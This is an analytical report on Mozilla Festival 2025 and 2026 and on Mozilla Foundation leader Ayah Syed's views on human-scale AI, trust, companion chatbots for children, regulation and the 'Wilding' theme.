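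Her first example was advertising. She understood why people hate it and the incentives it creates, but asked, "How else do you fund a free and open web?" She did not mean that advertising was the only way. The question matters to Mozilla because Google's advertising money has long supported Firefox. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Subscriptions exclude people who can't pay, and public money can give governments influence over what they fund. Syed left the question open for people at the festival to debate.

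She also asked what happens to search engine optimisation, the craft of getting a website noticed by search engines, when AI agents do the searching. One of the speakers she was looking forward to was the head of innovation at LVMH, the luxury goods group, who was thinking about how to create a luxury experience for an AI agent. The use of agents makes her first question more urgent for publishers, because a person who visits a free news site may at least glance at the advertisements, whereas software that reads the article for that person will not buy the advertised products unless someone has told it to.

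Syed opened the festival with the technology writer Anil Dash, Barcelona's deputy mayor Jordi Valls Riera, and the event producer Rocio O'Rourke. Mozilla Festival (2025) describes their session as an invitation to rethink how technology, creativity and community shape the digital future. The session included a joint announcement with the city. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin then gave the theme a more political meaning. According to Mozilla Festival's summary, she spoke about how power works through inherited stories, including the myths behind laws and institutions, and how people can break free of them. On the last day, Syed and O'Rourke thanked the session hosts, the volunteers and the "wranglers", who help to curate the programme.

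Hana Memon, a 23-year-old developer at the campaign group Gen Z for Change, gave perhaps the clearest example of what there is to unlearn. She told Dunn at the festival that Instagram had held her data since she was about ten, and that her generation had grown up with poor privacy practices as the norm and become desensitised to them. She also described a session where Americans were asked whether they would rather trust big technology companies or federal agencies. Slightly more than half chose the companies, which Memon found scary. The result is also a problem for Mozilla, whose case for alternatives relies on people distrusting the companies they already use.

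### Who could come

Syed wanted the festival to bring in people earlier festivals had left out. Dunn, who had been to two, remembered a crowd that was largely white, nerdy, northern European and preoccupied with privacy. Syed had never been to one. She couldn't afford it as a student, and something had got in the way every year since. At a Mozilla gathering, someone had told her she didn't "really look like an open source person". She asked what that meant and got no clear reply, but she took the remark as an honest slip that showed whom people expect to find in such places.

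In October, she said that many people outside Europe and North America were struggling to get visas in time for the festival, and that many civil society groups had suddenly lost funding earlier in the year. Some of the communities she invited didn't know what Mozilla was. She warned that the festival might have "first pancake vibes", meaning tasty but not quite ready.

Afterwards Syed discussed the festival with Helen Turvey, a Mozilla board member who had attended every one except the first, in Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says MozFest 2025* (2025). Turvey repeated what someone there had told Dunn, that it was the most inclusive Mozilla Festival they had ever attended. She said that in earlier years friends of hers had come to present their ideas and felt unwelcome, sometimes because they were "a bit too political" and sometimes because of their colour or gender. Dunn found the 2025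 festival more global, political and creative than earlier ones, which she remembered as drier and more technical.

The programme partly supports this. On the first morning Paz Peña, a Mozilla fellow, described court cases over data centres in Chile and Uruguay. During a severe drought, Uruguay's government had called a planned Google data centre's water use a corporate secret, but a court rejected that claim. Birhane gave the uncensored version of a talk that, according to Dunn, someone had tried to censor at the AI for Good conference a few months before. She said she no longer had to tiptoe around Israel's contracts with Google and Microsoft. A festival that turned people away for being too political would probably not have hosted that talk.

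But a wider range of subjects does not guarantee a wider range of people. Pablo Jiménez Arandia, a reporter based in Barcelona, told the same data centre panel about villagers he had gone to Mexico to meet, who lose their water almost daily and did not know that the Microsoft data centres beside them used any. The verdict on inclusiveness came from people who attended, so it left out anyone whose visa never arrived. Syed and Turvey gave no figures for how many people this affected. Dunn is also a sympathetic source. Mozilla hosted her, she moderated three panels, and she saw hardly any sessions besides her own.

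Syed told Computer Says Maybe that she judges whether a session has worked by looking around in the five minutes afterwards for pairs of people angling their phones towards each other to swap contact details. She is satisfied if she sees three to five pairs. This is a good test of whether people have made new connections, because old friends already have each other's numbers. Over time she would also like to know how many people in the community ask one another for advice, write something together or invest together, whether or not Mozilla is involved. These are sensible measures of how well the people present got on, but a festival attended only by three hundred northern European privacy engineers could score very highly on them. To find out whether the festival had widened participation, the Foundation would need other figures, such as how many invited speakers stayed away because they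 couldn't get a visa or afford the fare, and how many of those who came were there for the first time.

Syed's plans for later festivals were mostly about what happens once people arrive. She wanted to bring back more of the old hacker spirit and add a youth zone with building toys. Turvey's daughter had found the opening keynote easy to follow until the adults began discussing it and tried to sound as clever as the speaker. Syed also wanted to train the wranglers to spot a promising conversation and immediately turn it into a working session. This had already happened once, at a meeting of funders the day before the festival. Some funders will back a project that may fail and others will accept political risk, but those at the meeting did not know who would take which risk. Syed sent them to a whiteboard to work it out and told them to burn anything about political risk afterwards. Groups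 that had just lost their grants could find a list of funders willing to take political risks more useful than a free ticket.

The visa problem is harder to solve. Dunn left with the impression that Mozilla had signed up for three more years in Barcelona. Turvey thought that staying there would let local people make the festival their own, as she said had happened at Ravensbourne, a college in London. But visas are issued by Spain, not the city, under rules it shares with most of Europe, so the arrangement Syed hopes for with "the government" would have to be made at that level. Until then, people who can't get a visa can watch the live stream, which carries the talks but not the corridor conversations that Syed values most. The Foundation could also hold smaller gatherings in countries that more of them can enter.

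## Human-scale AI and "Wilding": appearances of 2026

The festival returned to Barcelona in October 2026. On 2 September, Syed had given her main interview of the year to The Solve Effect, a podcast from MIT Solve, which helps social entrepreneurs find money and partners. MIT Solve also published an edited transcript. The host, Hala Hanna, admires Syed and rarely pressed her, but she did ask what nobody should build. Syed had been unable to answer that question about therapy chatbots the year before.

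### Cranes and pencils

Hanna asked what the "Linux moment" of AI would be, referring to the free operating system that volunteers began and that much of the internet now runs on. Syed answered with "human-scale AI", the theme of the next round of the Foundation's incubator. She meant people using "small, local, open, connected models" to build what their communities need, without going through a large company. She said that using ChatGPT for everything is "like using a crane to pick up a pencil".

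Size is only part of this definition. A small model that a phone maker puts on every handset it sells would not be a community's own technology. The joke about the crane is fair for a lot of everyday work, such as sorting a clinic's letters. Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, goes further. In remarks reported by MIT News, she said the present scale of AI is "unnecessary" for realising its benefits. Yet Mozilla itself had relied on a large model that spring, Anthropic's Mythos, to find bugs in Firefox, so Syed's claim that most jobs don't need the biggest model is easier to defend than Hao's.

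Syed did not explain "connected", but a talk at the October festival suggested one meaning. Doug Belshaw, a Mozilla alumnus, heard Dave Buckley of OpenMined compare today's AI to mainframe computers and propose a network instead. Belshaw (2026) reports in *What I learned at MozFest 2026* that Buckley's slides showed three open models together beating a frontier model at half the cost. The models can check one another's work, and the service keeps running if one fails. This is promising, though three open models aren't necessarily small, and a combination that wins on one set of tasks may lose on another.

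Syed also compared human-scale AI to Firefox, which gave people a way onto the web that didn't depend on Netscape or Microsoft. However, Firefox grew out of code that Netscape had released in 1998, much as today's community projects grow out of models that companies choose to release. Firefox's volunteers could read and rewrite all of that code, whereas people who download a model seldom know everything that went into it.

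The Mozilla Foundation set up the incubator to take projects from prototype to sustainability by pairing them with users, contributors, mentors and funders. The incubator's funding is also human-scale. For a round on AI and democracy, the foundation planned to divide $1 million among ten projects, an average of $100,000 each, which could pay for adapting an existing model.

Hanna gave two examples from entrepreneurs MIT Solve supports. Kate Kallot's company Amini works with governments, including those of Barbados and Kenya, on data centres that fit in shipping containers. CoMapeo, a tool made with Indigenous communities, lets them document illegal mining and logging without reliable internet or a central server holding their data. CoMapeo illustrates local control better, although Hanna didn't mention AI when describing it.

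Syed's own example was Mozilla Data Collective, which the Foundation had spun out as a company a few months before. It runs a marketplace that lets people who create data charge for it and control its use, and assures buyers that the sellers obtained it fairly. People had asked for more data on accessibility, and one result was a collection of stuttered Mandarin speech. "Human-scale" can still involve many people, since roughly one person in a hundred stutters, which makes millions of Mandarin speakers.

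### Trust and the Firefox switch

Syed predicted that as technology gets easier to build, trust will become "the moat", or what protects a business from its competitors. She acknowledged that this is a bet. One reason to doubt it is that many people stay for years on social networks they distrust because their friends are there. Syed also admitted that putting a community first reduces revenue in the short term. She described product-community fit as a balance with the market, a milder position than her attack on hypergrowth the previous October.

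Syed's example of a company keeping faith with its users was the "kill switch" that Firefox introduced in 2026 to turn off its AI features. She called it a way of "living choice in the product", but did not mention the user protest that led to it. Tangermann's *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features* reports that devoted users revolted after Mozilla's new chief executive announced that Firefox would become an AI browser, and that Mozilla then promised the switch.

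Mozilla deserves credit for listening to complaints, but the blogger Youssuff (2026) objected that the company was leaving it up to users to avoid AI. Syed made much the same point later in the interview, when she said it was unfair to tell someone working four jobs that making technology work is "on you". That person will probably keep the browser's default settings. But if everything were off by default, some people would never discover features they'd like. When Mozilla staff polled users of the social network Mastodon, 49 percent wanted to be able to turn translation back on while the other AI features stayed off.

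### What should nobody build?

Syed's "absolutely not" was about human attachment. She argued that social media companies designed their products to capture attention. Instagram used to tell people they were all caught up, but endless scrolling later removed that natural stopping point. Chatbots used for loneliness or romance put something more basic at risk, the ability to form attachments at all. Friends sometimes disagree, and sometimes one has to apologise. Children are still learning how this works, so Syed would not allow children and preteens to "go down this pathway".

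Hanna asked whether the rule was foreseeable harm, reversibility, consent, or concentration of power, and Syed said it was all of them. She then called "we don't know, so we should ban it" a common fallacy. She preferred to watch an uncertain technology closely, which requires open systems that outsiders can audit. But she had just supported keeping children away from companion chatbots, partly because nobody fully understands the consequences. Reversibility could reconcile the two positions, since an adult can give up a bad app but a child can't redo the years spent using one. Syed didn't make this argument, though it's probably the best one available to her.

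Towards the end, she said technology should help people stay close until they can meet, and shouldn't replace the meeting. Her grandmother sees Syed's two children on FaceTime, and the calls make their visits warmer. Her more general test for any technology was to ask, "is this helping us become better humans?" If the answer is no, she said, "throw it into the ocean". The test makes more sense for technology that affects how people relate to each other than for kitchen appliances.

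Suppose a company offers a chatbot to an eleven-year-old boy who stutters and avoids speaking at school. It will talk with him every evening and never interrupt or laugh. After a month of practice, he might start answering questions in class, in which case the chatbot has brought him closer to other people. Or he might find it so much easier to talk to than his classmates that he stops trying to talk to them. Syed's test can distinguish these outcomes, but the same software could produce either, and his parents and a regulator have to decide before they know which one they will get.

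The four rules don't settle it either. Dependence is a foreseeable harm. The boy can stop using the chatbot, but he can't get back a year spent without friends. His parents can consent for him, but he is the one who may grow attached to it. Concern about concentrated power would favour a small model on the family's own computer, where recordings of his voice could stay at home, but he could become just as attached to that one. Syed didn't say whether failing any one rule is enough to forbid a system or whether the rules are considerations to weigh. This chatbot should not exist under the first reading, but it might be worth having under the second.

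A better design would make the case easier. The company could offer ten-minute exercises with a clear end, leave out the affectionate personality, and ask the boy to try each phrase on a real person. Researchers could then compare children who used the app with similar children who didn't, and count how often each group talked to other people. Syed's test is useful here because it shows that researchers should measure the boy's conversations with people rather than his hours with the app. Open code would let outsiders check the design, but not whether he had made any friends.

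### Seat belts, toasters and the end of society

Syed had plenty to say to Hanna about regulation, which hardly came up in her 2025 podcast interview. She said that governments keep telling themselves they are behind industry, and she told them "pencils down". In her view, they should decide what they want, avoid rushing into bad or imperfect laws before they understand the technology, and learn about it from people who don't profit from it. She also gave a better answer to the young activist who had once told her that her own generation never had the good internet. Syed said that young people now have to know the dangers to enjoy the possibilities, and that it is up to their elders, "the aunties and the uncles", to set the right rules.

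Her examples don't fit well with her advice to wait. Car crashes threw people through windscreens for a long time, she said, before a professor at Johns Hopkins gathered the evidence that led to car seats and seat belts. Early toasters exploded in people's faces until product liability law forced makers to test them. Every law is imperfect, and drivers would have been better off with a clumsy seat belt rule than with none. Product liability is also after-the-fact work in Syed's terms, but it still made toasters safer.

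Her most convincing example came from The Markup, whose reporters collected more than a million internet service offers in 45 cities and found that major providers gave some of their worst deals to poorer and less white neighbourhoods. The newsroom then published its tools so that people could investigate their own areas. Residents of Los Angeles took the matter to the city council, and according to Syed, the city became the first to outlaw discrimination in internet pricing and access. She urged people to start equally small with AI. A parent whose child's school adopts an AI curriculum can ask who the partner is and where the data goes.

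Syed came closest to discussing AI escaping human control in a joke. In her telling, the companies say that if you don't use the technology, you'll fall behind, "you won't have a job, and all of society will end". The warning about falling behind is a sales pitch, but the other two are predictions that could come true regardless of who profits from repeating them. Human-scale AI doesn't help much here, because a village that runs its own small model is still exposed to what other people's large models do.

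### Posters in New York

Three weeks after the interview, the Foundation put up posters on walls and barricades around New York. Some were near the United Nations during its General Assembly, and others were in neighbourhoods popular with tech workers. The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026) reported that the campaign contrasted famous billionaires with little-known technologists from Mozilla's fellowship programme. One poster mocked Zuckerberg's move into eyewear, a reference to people who have used Meta's camera glasses to harass strangers. Musk and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also appeared in the campaign. Another poster featured Rose Njeri Tunguru, a fellow who is building a system to help Kenyans verify election results independently.

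Ziyaad Bhorat, the Foundation's vice president of imagination and strategic growth, said the aim was to "poke a hole in the mythology" that innovation happens in only one way. In the subheading of *A hard-hitting ad campaign throws shade at Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg*, Foley (2026) described the aim as a better future that "won't just be built by billionaires". Syed had made a similar point to Hanna. She said that young people hear that the innovators are Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and that this is the first idea to reject.

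Tunguru is a good choice because voters who doubt an official count need a way to check it, whatever they think of Elon Musk. The posters may also have reached people who would never read a policy paper. But after a joke about creepy glasses, somebody still has to argue for a rule on covert filming, and the Foundation had closed its advocacy division two years earlier. On the day it reported on the posters, The News International also carried a headline about AI leaders preparing to brief the UN amid concerns that the technology "could slip beyond human control". The posters it described were about a different worry, who gets to be an inventor.

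### Wilding in Barcelona

The 2026 festival ran from 28 to 30 October at Fabra i Coats, a former textile factory that Belshaw much preferred to the previous year's venue. The schedule in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Festival 2026* lists 109 sessions, including a lab called "Attack the AI. Then Defend It.", a workshop on digital archives of Sudanese heritage and a session on self-hosted AI for human rights evidence. The Mozilla Foundation said it created more than half of the programme with its community. A track for 13- to 17-year-olds partly provided the youth zone that Syed had wanted in 2025.

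The theme of Mozilla Festival 2026 was "Wilding". The festival's description, reproduced in APC's *Mozilla Festival 2026*, draws on gardens and forests left to regenerate. It applies the idea to community-owned networks, open protocols, and federated platforms, where many separately run servers exchange messages. Zeina Abi Assy, the festival's director, explained the theme through a visit to her family in Lebanon, where she found relief from the threat of war in the wildflowers that grow all over the country. In *Wilding at Mozilla Festival*, Abi Assy (2026) writes that she wants technology designed "like a grove rather than a fortress".

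These are the Foundation's and Abi Assy's words, not Syed's. Syed made a similar point in the MIT Solve interview, saying her work was about "creating the conditions for many worlds to exist" rather than making one thing.

The two plant images lead to different policies. Wildflowers come up by themselves, but Abi Assy's relatives pick the fruit in their olive grove every October. A federated platform is more like the grove, since someone has to pay for each server, update it and remove the abuse. The description of an Edinburgh workshop on the same subject that May raised the harder problem of how monopolies grew out of a decentralised internet if decentralisation is enough to keep it healthy. The metaphor addresses this only if it includes someone who keeps the strongest species in check, which on the internet is mostly a job for competition law.

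"We need to rewild the internet", a 2024 article by Maria Farrell and Robin Berjon, inspired the workshop. According to RIPE Labs' *Maria Farrell*, the article went viral and has appeared in three translations. Burns (2026), a friend of both writers, accused Mozilla in *Rewilding the Web, Maria's Version* of an "appalling theft" of their idea for its theme. Mozilla's *MozFest 2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) did describe wilding as "a call to rewild the internet". But "theft" is too strong a word, because nobody owns the metaphor, which ecologists were using long before any of them.

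The complaint about money is harder to dismiss. In a post that Burns reproduces, Berjon wrote that if he were going to work for several weeks at $20 an hour, he would rather do it for organisations that couldn't afford to pay people. Burns took this as a response to an insulting offer from Mozilla. If she is right, the foundation made a poor offer even though its director says creators "deserve to be paid".

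People who went to MozFest 2026 seem to have enjoyed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, sent four staff members. Collings, York and colleagues (2026) wrote in *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026* that their field seemed to be finding a balance between responding to AI and imagining a fairer digital future. Belshaw thought the conversations in the corridors were the best part, and Syed also values these most.

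One of his conversations began at Newcastle Airport, where he spotted the Mozilla.ai stickers on Peter Wilson's laptop. Wilson had argued in a blog post that February that AI infrastructure should be treated like water or electricity, because once one company owns a region's data centres and power contracts, others can hardly compete. He suggested cooperatives for smaller facilities, and shared ownership in which a community's stake grows as the original investors get their money back.
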